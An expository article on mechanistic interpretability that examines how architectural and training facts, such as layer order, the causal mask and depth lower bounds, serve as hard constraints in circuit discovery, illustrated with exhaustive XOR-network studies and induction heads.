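# Architecture and training facts as hard constraints in circuit discovery

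## What circuit discovery searches for and what a hard constraint removes

Circuit discovery is part of mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer trained neural networks into algorithms a person can follow. A researcher picks one behaviour of a network, such as repeating a name from earlier in a text, and looks for the components that produce it and the steps they carry out. Researchers mostly do this by experiment, switching components off or swapping their values and watching how the output changes. Several incompatible explanations often fit the results. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks small enough for them to list every candidate explanation, and found that more than one got a perfect score.

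Researchers can reduce the number of explanations by using what they know about the network apart from the experiments. Its designers fixed the order of its layers, and its training data may be public. A fact is a hard constraint when it is used to rule out explanations regardless of their experimental score. A soft preference, such as one for smaller circuits, only ranks explanations.

Two large industrial teams have shifted their priorities from full reverse engineering to work with a more immediate use in AI safety. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced the change at Google DeepMind in December 2025, and *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar one at Anthropic in December 2026. Work on circuits continues elsewhere, including at the company Goodfire, where Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already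 Clean*, based on studies of individual neurons, that the outlook is better than much of the field believes.

### The transformer as a graph

Most circuit research on language models concerns decoder-only transformers. Such a model processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. It first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. Each token position then has its own vector, called the residual stream, which the model's layers update. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes these as parallel processing streams. In the model Gaperon, the vector has 4,096 entries and passes through 32 layers.

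Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multi-layer perceptron, a small feedforward network). Attention heads move information between positions. At a given position, a head scores every position it can attend to, converts the scores into weights that add up to one, and uses them to average what it reads from those positions. It then writes a transformed version of that average into the stream at its own position. The MLP processes each position separately, so it moves no information between positions. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores at the last position give the prediction.

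Heads and MLPs add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so at any depth the stream is the sum of the original token vector and the outputs of all earlier layers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) builds its analysis on this property. It also shows that the usual textbook formula, which stacks the outputs of a layer's heads and multiplies them by one large matrix, is equivalent to running each head separately and adding the results. A head in layer 20 can therefore directly read what a head in layer 3 wrote, unless a layer in between has cancelled it. *Weight Patching* (2026) applies the same decomposition to single MLP neurons, each of which adds its own term to the sum.

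The causal mask allows each position to attend only to itself and earlier positions. The residual stream at position 5 therefore depends only on tokens 1 to 5 at every layer.

These facts are enough to draw the network as a computational graph. The nodes are heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from one component to a later one that reads its output from the residual stream. A circuit is a subgraph that a researcher proposes as the part producing the behaviour. The formal definition by Méloux and colleagues also requires it to contain at least one path from the input to the output. The architecture determines which edges exist. In most transformers, a layer's MLP reads the output of the heads in the same layer. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) notes that the two run in parallel in GPT-J, so those edges are absent and any explanation that relies on one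 is wrong for that model. A graph with a hundred edges allows 2^100 different selections, about 10^30, which is too many to test one by one.

### How researchers test a candidate

The simplest test is ablation. The researcher replaces a component's output with zero, its average, or the value it takes on some other input, and measures how much the behaviour degrades.

Activation patching is a more controlled version that needs three runs of the model. Suppose the behaviour is recalling where a landmark stands. In the clean run, the input is "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of", and the researcher stores every internal value. In the corrupt run, the input is the same sentence about the Colosseum. The third run repeats the corrupt one, but the researcher replaces one component's value with its stored value from the clean run and lets everything after it run normally. If the answer moves from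 Rome towards Paris, that component carries enough information to shift the answer. Researchers call this denoising. Noising places a corrupt value into the clean run instead, to test whether the component is necessary.

Both tests can give misleading results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the choice of replacement value can change which circuit a method recovers from the same model on the same task. Self-repair can also make a component the model normally relies on look dispensable, because later components sometimes compensate when an earlier one is removed. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* lists self-repair among the reasons why near-complete reverse engineering still seems far out of reach to the DeepMind team.

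Faithfulness is the usual standard for a finished circuit. A faithful circuit reproduces the full model's behavior by the same internal steps. Researchers can directly measure how well the behavior matches. Méloux and colleagues use the circuit error, the share of inputs on which the circuit alone and the full model give different answers. It is much harder to check whether the internal steps match, because a subgraph with zero circuit error may still reach its answers by a path that the full model does not use. Even the measurement of behavior depends on which connections stay active during the test. Bayat Makou and colleagues observe that most studies keep all the outgoing connections of each selected component, so the tested circuit contains more edges than the method selected.

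### Two routes to an explanation

A complete explanation consists of an algorithm and a statement of where in the network it runs. Méloux and colleagues sort existing methods by which of the two comes first.

In the "where-then-what" approach, the researcher first looks for a subgraph that reproduces the behaviour and then interprets it. An automated method might start from the whole graph and remove edges one at a time, choosing those whose removal changes the output least. To interpret the remaining subgraph, the researcher usually combines data analysis with human judgement, and might conclude that one head finds the earlier copy of the token and another writes the answer.

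The other route, "what-then-where", begins with a complete algorithm that has named intermediate variables. For a network that recognises rectangles, these might be the presence of edges and the presence of right angles. The researcher then searches the activations for something that behaves like each variable. In the main test, the researcher swaps the supposed variable between two inputs and checks whether the network's output changes as the algorithm predicts. The share of successful swaps is the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). A weakness of this route is that somebody has to think of the algorithm first, and Méloux and colleagues note that no systematic method exists for choosing which candidates to test.

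Neither route led to a unique answer in their small networks. They found several circuits with zero error, several consistent interpretations of a single circuit, several algorithms with perfect IIA, and several places in the network where the same algorithm fit.

The graph that a subgraph search runs on already encodes layer order. It has no backward edges, so the search cannot return one, and checking layer order afterwards removes no candidates. Layer order matters more when a researcher proposes an algorithm and assigns its steps to parts of the model. If step two needs the result of step one, the two steps cannot sit in two heads of the same layer, however well that placement scores, because all the heads in a layer read the residual stream before any of them writes to it.

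### The logic of exclusion

Circuit discovery runs a battery of tests on a set of candidate explanations for a behaviour. The candidates that pass every test form an equivalence class, because the tests cannot distinguish them. A hard constraint then removes the members of that class that violate it.

S = { e in H : e satisfies C and e passes T }

Adding C can only shrink S, and it requires no new experiments. This is especially useful when experiments are expensive or when, as with self-repair, more of them would not settle the question.

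A hard constraint does harm when the true explanation violates C. The constraint removes that explanation from S, and later tests can't restore it because they only remove members. Evidence can still overturn a soft preference. Suppose a researcher gives an explanation a prior probability of one in a thousand, and later tests favour it over its rivals by ten thousand to one. The explanation is then ahead by about ten to one. If its prior had been zero, its probability would have stayed at zero despite the same evidence.

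Researchers can sometimes detect a wrong constraint. If C excludes the truth and the tests are strict, S may be empty, and the researcher then knows that something is wrong with C, H or the tests. But this only works if the tests reliably reject false explanations. When the equivalence class is large, which is also what makes constraints attractive, some false member will probably satisfy C as well. The researcher is then left with a short list of explanations, or only one, and the search appears to have succeeded.

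A constraint can also be sound but useless. If every explanation in the equivalence class already satisfies it, S stays the same size. It is therefore useful to know how many explanations a fact removed as well as whether the fact is true, but a researcher who never listed the alternatives can't count how many were removed.

The choice of H is itself a restriction, though it is rarely called one. *Weight Patching* uses whole attention heads and individual MLP neurons as its units. Bayat Makou and colleagues draw edges between components without distinguishing token positions, and they state that their study does not cover specialisation at the level of positions or of features inside a component. Any explanation at a finer grain than H allows is excluded without being tested.

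### Four grades of constraint

A mistaken exclusion is permanent, so it matters a great deal how well established the fact behind it is. Commonly used facts fall into four grades.

Layer order, the causal mask and weights kept frozen during training are constraints that are **true by construction**. They hold for every input, and a researcher can go wrong only by misdescribing the network (for example, by forgetting that GPT-J runs its heads and MLPs in parallel) or by inferring too much from the constraint. The second error is easy to make with the causal mask. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026), which studies a trigger circuit in Gaperon, starts from the fact that only the last position has access to the entire input. This rules out any explanation in which an earlier position computes something from the full input. The paper also calls the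 last position the "natural locus" for the trigger circuit, which is a reasonable preference but not something the mask enforces. If the trigger words come before the end of the prompt, an earlier position can process them and compute an intermediate result that the last position then uses.

Some theorems show that a network with a given architecture cannot perform a task unless it is large enough. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) study a simple form of copying in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*. The model must find the most recent earlier occurrence of the current token and output the token that followed it. They prove that a one-layer transformer can do this on inputs of length n only if the product of the number of heads, the embedding dimension and the bits of numerical precision grows at least in proportion to n. A two-layer transformer needs only a constant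 number of heads, a constant embedding dimension and precision that grows with the logarithm of n.

The proof turns the transformer into a messaging scheme. Alice holds k bits and Bob holds an index. Alice sends Bob one message, and Bob must then name the bit at his index. She has to send at least k bits because she does not know which one he wants. Their data is interleaved into one sequence, in which Bob puts a question mark before the bit he wants and a zero before each of the others. The sequence ends with another question mark, so the correct output there is Bob's bit. A head's output at the final position is a weighted average over all tokens, so Alice can summarise her half with one averaged vector and one normalising number per head, and Bob can compute the rest. If the transformer solves the task, these summaries are a valid message and must total at least k bits. Their total length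 is a constant c times the number of heads times the dimension times the precision, so this product must be at least k. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) uses the same reduction for the task of following the single edge that leaves a given point in a graph, where the required size grows with the number of edges.

The theorem rules out a one-layer model only when the input is long relative to the model's size. For a model with 12 heads, a dimension of 768 and 16-bit numbers, the product is 147,456. Since n equals 2k + 1, the theorem rules this model out only for inputs longer than about 295,000 tokens, even with c set to 1, which is lower than the proof's own rounding permits. At a context of 1,024 tokens, the proof gives no reason to think the model cannot do the task, though it may still be unable to. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) includes the condition when it restates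 the result, limiting it to single-layer transformers whose size grows more slowly than the input or does not grow at all. A researcher who shortens this to "one layer cannot do induction" drops the condition and excludes one-layer models regardless of their size or the input length.

**Regularities seen in training.** Elhage and colleagues trained small attention-only transformers and found that induction heads, the heads that carry out this kind of copying, developed only in models with at least two attention layers. Sanford and colleagues also cite earlier experiments by Bietti and others, who had difficulty training one-layer transformers on the task with data generated in one particular way, while two-layer models learned it. The theorem does not cover the 12-head model above, so observations like these are the main reason to doubt that the model copies in this way. They are good evidence,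 but only about what training tended to find in certain small models on certain data. A wider model or a different data mix could be an exception, so it would be safer to use such regularities to rank explanations than to rule them out.

Researchers commonly treat three assumptions as facts. They assume that a network stores each variable along a straight direction in its activation space (linear encoding), that a small part of the network carries out the behaviour (sparsity), and that each task has one mechanism. Méloux and colleagues call sparsity a key assumption of mechanistic interpretability and cite pruning studies in its support. Those studies show that a small subnetwork can approximate the whole network, but pruning does not test whether the intact network actually works through that subnetwork.

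Researchers who assume that a task has one mechanism have tended to assume that it also has one circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran a discovery algorithm repeatedly under the same conditions and obtained different subgraphs that did the same job. Their results are evidence against a unique circuit but not against a single mechanism, at least for the copying task they studied. Finding two different circuits therefore doesn't establish that the network has two mechanisms.

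Superposition, the idea that networks represent unrelated concepts with the same neurons when they have too few neurons to separate them, is a similar case. Many researchers took it as a reason to stop looking for single-neuron explanations and to train a second model to untangle the activations first. Cammarata, who helped find the circuit that introduced the idea, now thinks that circuit was misread. In the circuit, from the image model InceptionV1, a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, but Cammarata reports that nothing later in the network uses the combination. With ordinary architectural improvements, and no change in model size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this view as a working hypothesis, and it may not hold for language models in general. If it does, a search that excluded single-neuron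 explanations because of superposition would have excluded the right ones.

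## Tiny networks computing XOR: counting every explanation

The exhaustive searches by Méloux and colleagues show how large an equivalence class can be. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output neuron. It is a plain feedforward network without attention or a residual stream, so each neuron takes input only from the layer before it. They trained it to compute XOR (exclusive or), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. The network has 18 connections, so there are 2^18, or 262,144, possible subsets of connections to keep, few enough for a computer to test them all.

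### The four searches

The researchers first searched for circuits. For each candidate, they deleted every neuron and connection outside it and ran the remainder on XOR data as if it were a complete network. They found 85 circuits that got every answer right.

The second search interpreted those circuits by assigning a logic gate to each neuron, one layer at a time. Suppose a neuron's activation is 0.9 when both inputs are 0, 0.5 when one of them is 1, and 0.1 when both are 1. If everything above 0.3 counts as a 1, the neuron computes NAND ("not both"). If the cut-off is 0.7, the same neuron computes NOR ("neither"). Both readings fit the activations, so the search keeps both and continues to the next layer with each. The 85 circuits had 535.8 interpretations each on average, or 45,543 in total. This is an undercount because the search ignores gates spread over several neurons.

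The other two searches start from the algorithm. One lists formulas made of AND, OR and NOT that compute XOR. The other takes a formula and tries to match each of its intermediate steps to some neurons and ranges of their activations, scoring each match by its IIA. Two binary inputs allow four input pairs, so there are 16 ways to choose one pair to run and one to take a swapped value from. In a perfect mapping, the formula predicts the network's output in all 16 cases for every intermediate step. The researchers counted only minimal mappings, leaving out any that were narrower versions of another. They tried only two formulas on the main example and found 159 perfect minimal mappings, including some for each formula.

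### What depth rules out

A network's depth limits where it can compute XOR. A neuron in the first hidden layer forms the weighted sum w₁A + w₂B + b of the inputs A and B. With the usual activation functions, its output counts as 1 if the sum is above some cut-off and as 0 otherwise. The constant b can absorb the cut-off, so we can set the cut-off to zero. To compute XOR, the neuron must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so b ≤ 0, and 1 when exactly one input is 1, so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding the last two inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b > −b ≥ 0. The neuron therefore also outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, where XOR is 0. Any explanation in which a neuron in the first hidden layer computes XOR is wrong, whatever the weights are.

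Depth also limits the list of formulas. Infinitely many formulas compute XOR, since you can always add a redundant step. Méloux and colleagues assume that each neuron either passes a value on or computes one AND or OR, and that negation doesn't count as a gate. A network with two hidden layers and an output layer can then implement only formulas at most three gates deep. Of these, 56 compute XOR, treating formulas that differ only in the order of their inputs as the same.

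The architecture fixes the number of layers, but limiting formulas to three gates deep because the network has three layers depends on the assumption about neurons. A neuron that reads three values can output 1 whenever at least two of them are 1, which takes at least two levels of AND and OR gates. A formula four gates deep could therefore fit into three layers, and the search would exclude it. For XOR this probably matters little, because the deeper formulas are mostly padded versions of shallow ones. On a harder task, the same assumption could exclude the algorithm that the network runs.

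The two formulas tried on the main example are (A NAND B) AND (A OR B), and (NOT A AND B) OR (A AND NOT B). Working through the four possible inputs shows that both compute XOR:

| A | B | A NAND B | A OR B | First formula | NOT A AND B | A AND NOT B | Second formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
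| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The first formula checks that the inputs are not both 1 and that at least one of them is 1. The second checks whether only B is 1 and whether only A is 1, and accepts either case. Both formulas are two gates deep, so the depth limit doesn't rule out either.

The two formulas make different predictions about swaps. When both inputs are 1, the first formula predicts that changing the value of "at least one" leaves the output at 0, because "not both" is already 0. The second predicts that swapping in the value of "only A" from the input (1, 0) changes the output to 1. But each formula has its own mapping, so the predictions concern different interventions and can both be correct. As *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) notes, a high IIA for one explanation does not rule out a high IIA for an incompatible one.

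### How different the survivors are

Méloux and colleagues also describe a second XOR network of the same shape, with 59 perfect circuits and 114,230 interpretations. They list all 24 interpretations of one of these circuits. In half of them, one first-layer neuron computes NAND and another computes NOR, and in the other half the two are swapped. They cannot both compute NAND, because the later layers would then receive the same values for (0, 0) and (0, 1), for which XOR gives different answers. Other differences are slight. For example, the first two interpretations on the list differ only in whether the output neuron uses or ignores one of its inputs.

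The researchers tested all 56 formulas on this network, and four had perfect mappings. These four form two pairs of rewrites. The first pair is "not both, and at least one" and "not (both or neither)", which are equivalent by De Morgan's laws. Their mappings use the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged. The second pair only adds a redundant check that at least one input is 1. Across the four formulas there are 12 mappings, which form six pairs of mappings that use the same neurons with 0 and 1 exchanged.

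The ambiguity about location is more serious. In this network, "at least one" fits either of two neurons in the first hidden layer. Architectural facts don't rule out either one, since both are in the same layer and receive the same inputs.

The headline counts therefore overstate how many distinct algorithms fit, though more than one can still fit. The two formulas in the table are not rewrites of each other, and both had perfect mappings in the main example. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) treats two interpretations as equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other. By that standard, the rewrites are a single interpretation. The two formulas in the table are different interpretations, because the second XOR network has perfect mappings for the first formula and none for the second.

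Sun and Toneva also propose a test that doesn't require knowing the algorithm. To compare two networks, they create variants of each that should keep the same algorithm, then check whether a network's activations resemble those of its own variant more than those of the other network. The score is 1 if its own variant is closer half the time, as expected by chance, and 0 if its own variant is always closer. They tried this on transformers that detect whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, with 100 transformers for each of six hand-written algorithms. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers and two count them. The score averaged 0.43 within the sorting group and 0.01 between the two groups.

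For pretrained language models, the researchers made the variants by altering components outside a circuit that earlier work had found. On one task, that work had found different circuits in two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. The score averaged 0.13 between the families, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within them. These results are encouraging, but the method requires a circuit to start from, and if a model has many valid circuits, the variants depend on which one the researcher picks.

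### What changed the counts

Méloux and colleagues repeated the searches on many small networks trained on XOR and other logic gates. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. These figures leave out networks in which a search found nothing. Some of the growth reflects a larger search, since a network with five neurons per layer has 40 connections and about a trillion possible subsets. To keep the search manageable, the researchers tested only circuits that left out more than 30% of the network, so the true numbers are higher. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect minimal mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation.

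A follow-up on similar networks, *Characterizing Mechanistic Uniqueness and Identifiability Through Circuit Analysis*, also found that wider layers led to more equivalent circuits. Training methods that encourage sparsity were only weakly correlated with uniqueness, so making a network sparser may not leave it with a single explanation.

Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations. With three neurons per layer, the number fell significantly up to four gates, but further changes were not significant. The researchers had expected that a network trained on more tasks would use its neurons more efficiently and perhaps rely on a smaller part of the network for each task.

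The networks were also trained to a much lower error, with a loss of 10^-5 or less, to test whether they had so many explanations because they had not learned their gates precisely enough. This modestly reduced the number of algorithms that fit, but not the number of mappings per algorithm or the number of circuits. Some networks with random weights happened to compute a gate without any training, and these also had several explanations.

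Adding noise to the training inputs reduced the average number of perfect circuits from 52.3 to 28.6 but raised the average number of interpretations per circuit from 2,270 to 16,400. Total interpretations rose from 107,000 to 285,000. A researcher who counted only circuits would have concluded that noise makes the explanation less ambiguous. Neither the number of algorithms nor the number of mappings changed significantly.

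In another experiment, the researchers trained 100 networks on data in which some of the four inputs were more common than others. Networks trained on less balanced data tended to have more circuits and more interpretations in total, but fewer interpretations per circuit. The direction of the effect is more trustworthy than its size, because the line fitted to the circuit counts predicts a negative number of circuits for perfectly balanced data.

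A larger network gave a similar result. Méloux and colleagues trained a classifier to tell handwritten zeros from ones, with two layers of 128 neurons followed by several layers of three. They could not search the whole network, so they searched only the last few layers and found 3,209 valid circuits there. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers can continue through any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuit or at least 3,209. Bayat Makou and colleagues also found non-unique circuits in pretrained language models, where the model's confidence seems to matter. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of selected groups of neurons and found that alternatives were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

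### Whether the explanation has to be unique

Méloux and colleagues argue that having several incompatible explanations is a problem if the aim is to understand how the network works, but it may do no harm if the aim is to predict and control the network and the explanations serve that aim equally well. The second XOR network gives some support to the claim about control, since swapping the value of "at least one" at either of the two neurons had the predicted effect. Someone who only wanted to control the output could use either neuron. But explanations that have given the same predictions on every test so far can still give different ones for untried inputs or interventions.

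Choosing the simplest explanation did not narrow the candidates to one in their experiments. They also doubt that a researcher should dismiss an entirely different explanation because it uses one more node. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that simplicity can fail to single out an explanation even in a network with two internal nodes. Both nodes, A and B, copy a single input X, and the output is A OR B. If a researcher tests circuits by setting everything outside them to zero, A alone, B alone, and both together all give the right output. A and B tie as the smallest circuit, and no rule that treats the nodes alike can choose between them. Layer order can't distinguish them either if both are in the same layer.

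More interventions settle this case. With X at 0, setting A to 1 makes the network output 1, but the circuit containing only B still predicts 0, so it is ruled out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, leaving only the circuit with both nodes. A researcher who had used minimality as a hard constraint would have excluded that circuit before running the interventions. Here the researcher knows which interventions to try, but finding them in larger networks is an open problem.

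The same paper proposes that researchers treat explanations as statistical estimates. They would state which questions an explanation has to answer, which kinds of explanation they allow and how they measure error. If several explanations did equally well, they would report the whole equivalence class. Readers would then see that researchers chose to assume each neuron computes at most one AND or OR, and could judge the figure of 56 formulas accordingly. Researchers currently seldom report circuits with estimates of uncertainty or checks of stability, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025).

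The title refers to a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found apparent brain activity related to emotion. To catch similar errors in interpretability, the paper recommends running the same analysis on randomised versions of the network. If none of 20 randomised versions scores as well as the real network, the p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048. In one experiment, simple classifiers could predict the sentiment of film reviews from every layer of BERT, a pretrained language model, with accuracy well above chance, but none did significantly better than classifiers trained on randomised copies. This control can expose an explanation that fits a random network just as well, but it cannot be used to choose between two explanations that both pass.

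## Induction heads: what depth and the causal mask rule out

An induction head continues a pattern from earlier in the text. After "A B ... A", it makes B more likely. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define these heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens. The head attends to tokens that came right after earlier copies of the current token, and it raises the logit of the token it attends to. This definition doesn't specify how the head finds those tokens. Several algorithms could do it, but the layer order, the causal mask and the model's handling of position rule out some of them.

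### One sequence, token by token

In the standard account, a model needs two heads in different layers to predict the second "kite" in "blue kite over blue kite". At each position, a previous-token head attends to the position before and records which token is there. In a later layer, the induction head attends to a position whose record matches the current token and copies the token at that position.

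| Position | Token | Record left by the previous-token head | Induction head attends to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | blue | none | no match | none |
| 2 | kite | "previous token was blue" | no match | none |
| 3 | over | "previous token was kite" | no match | none |
| 4 | blue | "previous token was over" | position 2 | kite |
| 5 | kite | "previous token was blue" | position 3 | over |

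A single layer can't carry out this procedure. Before any attention, position 2 holds only the vector for "kite". A first-layer head at position 4 would have to attend to position 2 by comparing "blue" with "kite", and neither vector indicates that another "blue" came just before "kite". The head could easily attend to position 1, where the tokens match, but it would only read "blue" there.

The causal mask rules out a mirror image of the standard account, in which a first-layer head records at position 1 that the next token is "kite", and a later head at position 4 matches "blue" with "blue" and copies the record. This could happen in a model without a mask. In a decoder-only model, position 1 can't attend to position 2, so this explanation is wrong whatever the weights are.

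The previous-token head must be in an earlier layer than the induction head, which rules out about half of the possible placements. In a model with 12 layers of 12 heads, there are 20,592 ways to assign the two roles to different heads, and 9,504 of them meet this requirement. The induction head cannot be in layer 1, but it could be almost anywhere else. Olsson and colleagues found induction heads in the last layer of their small attention-only models, and mostly in the first half of their 24-layer and 40-layer models.

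### Reading the mechanism from the weights

Elhage and colleagues worked out the standard account in 2021 from the weights of small transformers without MLPs. A head has four weight matrices, Q, K, V and O. From the residual stream vector xᵢ at the current position it computes a query Qxᵢ, and from the vector xⱼ at each position it can attend to, a key Kxⱼ. The attention score is the dot product of the two:

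score(i, j) = xᵢᵀ(QᵀK)xⱼ

A head that attends from position i to position j with weight Aᵢⱼ adds Aᵢⱼ(OV)xⱼ to the residual stream at position i. Q and K affect the model only through the product QᵀK, which determines where the head attends, and O and V affect it only through OV, which determines what the head copies from there. Many different pairs of matrices have the same product, so an explanation that relies on individual entries of Q or K has no firm basis.

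The researchers expressed these matrices in terms of tokens by multiplying them by the matrices E, which turns tokens into vectors, and U, which turns vectors into logits. The product U(OV)E is a table of how attending to each token changes the logit of every token. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, it has 2.5 billion entries.

The next step is path expansion. Let L₁ and L₂ stand for the combined effect of the heads in layers 1 and 2. Each layer adds its output to the stream, so if we hold the attention weights fixed and ignore normalisation, the whole model is a product that multiplies out into a sum:

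logits = U(1 + L₂)(1 + L₁)E = UE + UL₁E + UL₂E + UL₂L₁E

Each term is a set of paths from the input tokens to the logits. With 12 heads per layer, there is one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through one head in each layer, or 169 in total. The direct path moves no information between positions, so it can only predict the next token from the current one.

A one-layer model has only the direct path and the single-head paths, so each head can learn only three-token patterns that Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams, such as "keep ... in mind". The head's query-key matrix links "keep" to "in", and its output-value matrix links "keep" to "mind". Since neither matrix relates all three tokens, a head that promotes both "keep ... in mind" and "keep ... at bay" must also promote "keep ... in bay" and "keep ... at mind". Elhage and colleagues often found such errors in their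 models.

The induction mechanism doesn't appear as one of the 144 two-head paths. It is in the attention weights of layer 2, which the expansion held fixed. To see it, we have to expand the second-layer score as well. After a previous-token head with matrices O₁ and V₁ has run, the stream at position j contains both the current token's vector, Etⱼ, and a transformed copy of the one before it, O₁V₁Etⱼ₋₁. One of the terms in the score is then

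(Etᵢ)ᵀ(QᵀK)(O₁V₁)Etⱼ₋₁

This term compares the current token with the token before position j. If the term is large whenever they match, the head attends to position j, which holds the token to copy. Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition because the earlier head's output enters through the key.

"A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits" reports that the matrices of its induction heads do match and copy, based on a summary statistic it describes as strong evidence but not proof. It also reports that removing the two-head paths from the model made little difference. The architecture allows those paths, so only an experiment could show that they matter little, and the result applies only to that model.

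A software bug had distorted the researchers' diagram of how the heads interact, and they later corrected it. The original diagram showed the induction heads relying on a single first-layer head. The corrected one shows that two of the induction heads also use a head that attends to the last several tokens.

### A second algorithm with two steps

The mask and the layer order also permit an algorithm that reverses the search. At position 4, an earlier head attends to the previous "blue" and copies its position, 1. A later head adds one and attends to position 2. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of method pointer arithmetic. The later head would pass the behavioural test for an induction head, because it attends to the right token and copies it.

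Pointer arithmetic needs positions that a head can copy from the residual stream. Many models add a position embedding, a vector identifying its position, to each token's vector at the start. The models in the 2021 study add position information only when computing queries and keys, so the stream holds no position for the first head to copy. The researchers concluded that this rules out pointer arithmetic for their models. It wouldn't be ruled out in a model that adds position embeddings to the stream, even if its induction heads behaved identically.

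### How far the one-layer theorem reaches

The standard account fails in one layer, but some other method might work there. The theorem by Sanford and colleagues limits this possibility. Any one-layer transformer that solves the task must grow in size as the input gets longer. This bound holds for any positional encoding and any function applied to the attention layer's output at the final position, so it still applies if an MLP follows the attention layer.

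The proof divides the input between Alice and Bob. Alice can summarise her part in a short message because in the first layer a token's key and value depend only on that token and its position. After one layer of attention, each position holds a mixture of her tokens and Bob's, so she can no longer compute the summary alone.

*Separations in the Representational Capabilities of Transformers and Recurrent Architectures* (2024) gives evidence that the argument can't be extended to two layers. For any way of dividing the input between Alice and Bob, some small two-layer transformer can check whether their halves are identical. Alice and Bob would need a message nearly as long as the input to check this themselves, so they can't simulate every small two-layer transformer with short messages.

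A wide enough one-layer model can still solve the task. If it has a separate head for every distance back from the current position, the heads can together copy the whole input to the last position, where a large enough MLP can look up the answer. This model satisfies the bound because its number of heads grows with the input's length. *The Head Complexity of Boolean Functions in Single-Layer Attention* (2026) notes that bounds of this type never rule out that a given number of heads could succeed with high enough dimension and precision.

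The theorem also doesn't cover models that are right most of the time. In the one-layer model that Elhage and colleagues examined, 10 of the 12 heads mostly copied tokens to places where they were plausible. Some heads came close to induction for particular words. The tokeniser stores " Ralph" with a leading space as one token but splits "Ralph" without the space into "R" and "alph". A head at "R" can attend back to an earlier " Ralph" and predict "alph". This association is memorised, so it doesn't work for arbitrary tokens, but someone testing for copying on ordinary text could mistake it for induction.

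### Changing the architecture to test the explanation

Olsson and colleagues tested why depth matters by changing the keys. In their "smeared key" architecture, each head replaces the key at position j with a blend of that key and the one before it:

new kⱼ = a·kⱼ + (1 − a)·kⱼ₋₁

Each head learns its own value of a, between 0 and 1. In the example, the key at position 2 now contains some of "blue", while the value there is still "kite". A single head at position 4 can match the key and copy the value, so a one-layer model can form an induction head. The lower bound no longer applies, because its proof requires each key to depend on only one token.

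In-context learning can be measured as how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th. In ordinary models with two or more layers, this advantage jumped from under 0.15 to about 0.4 nats (a unit of prediction error) early in training, just as induction heads formed. Ordinary one-layer models never gained much. With smeared keys, which mix each token's attention key with the previous token's, one-layer models did improve, and deeper models improved earlier than their ordinary counterparts.

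This result is evidence against a rival explanation that the researchers raise. The jump might mark the point at which a model learns to combine layers, with induction heads as only one of several consequences. A one-layer model has no layers to combine, yet it improved once its keys included the previous token. Small models, then, seem to have needed the previous token in their keys rather than more depth. The researchers are more cautious about large models, where other mechanisms may contribute.

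The rule "induction heads need two layers" therefore holds only for architectures in which each first-layer key depends on a single token. Applying it to a smeared-key model would rule out the correct explanation.

### Position leaks through the mask

In *Birth of a Transformer* (2023), which describes the same two-head mechanism, the previous-token head uses position embeddings to find its target. A lack of position embeddings doesn't rule out such a head, or the standard induction heads that depend on it, because the causal mask also gives the model information about position.

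Suppose every text begins with a special start token and a head scores all tokens equally. The start token receives a quarter of the attention at position 4 and a fifth at position 5. The head writes its average into the residual stream, and later layers can work out the position from the start token's share of that average.

In *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022) trained models with no position encoding. At 1.3 billion parameters, such a model reached a perplexity of 13.10, against 13.05 for one with learned position embeddings. (Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better.) The researchers also trained small classifiers to predict each token's position from the model's activations. The classifiers did no better than chance at the start of the network, but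 by the middle layers they did about as well as on the model with position embeddings. The model also used this information, since shuffling the tokens before the one it had to predict raised its average loss from about 4 to about 11.

They suggest that the mask lets a model estimate how many tokens come before the current one. To test this, they trained models that fill in missing words and have no causal mask. Perplexity was 147.18 without position encodings and about 4 with them.

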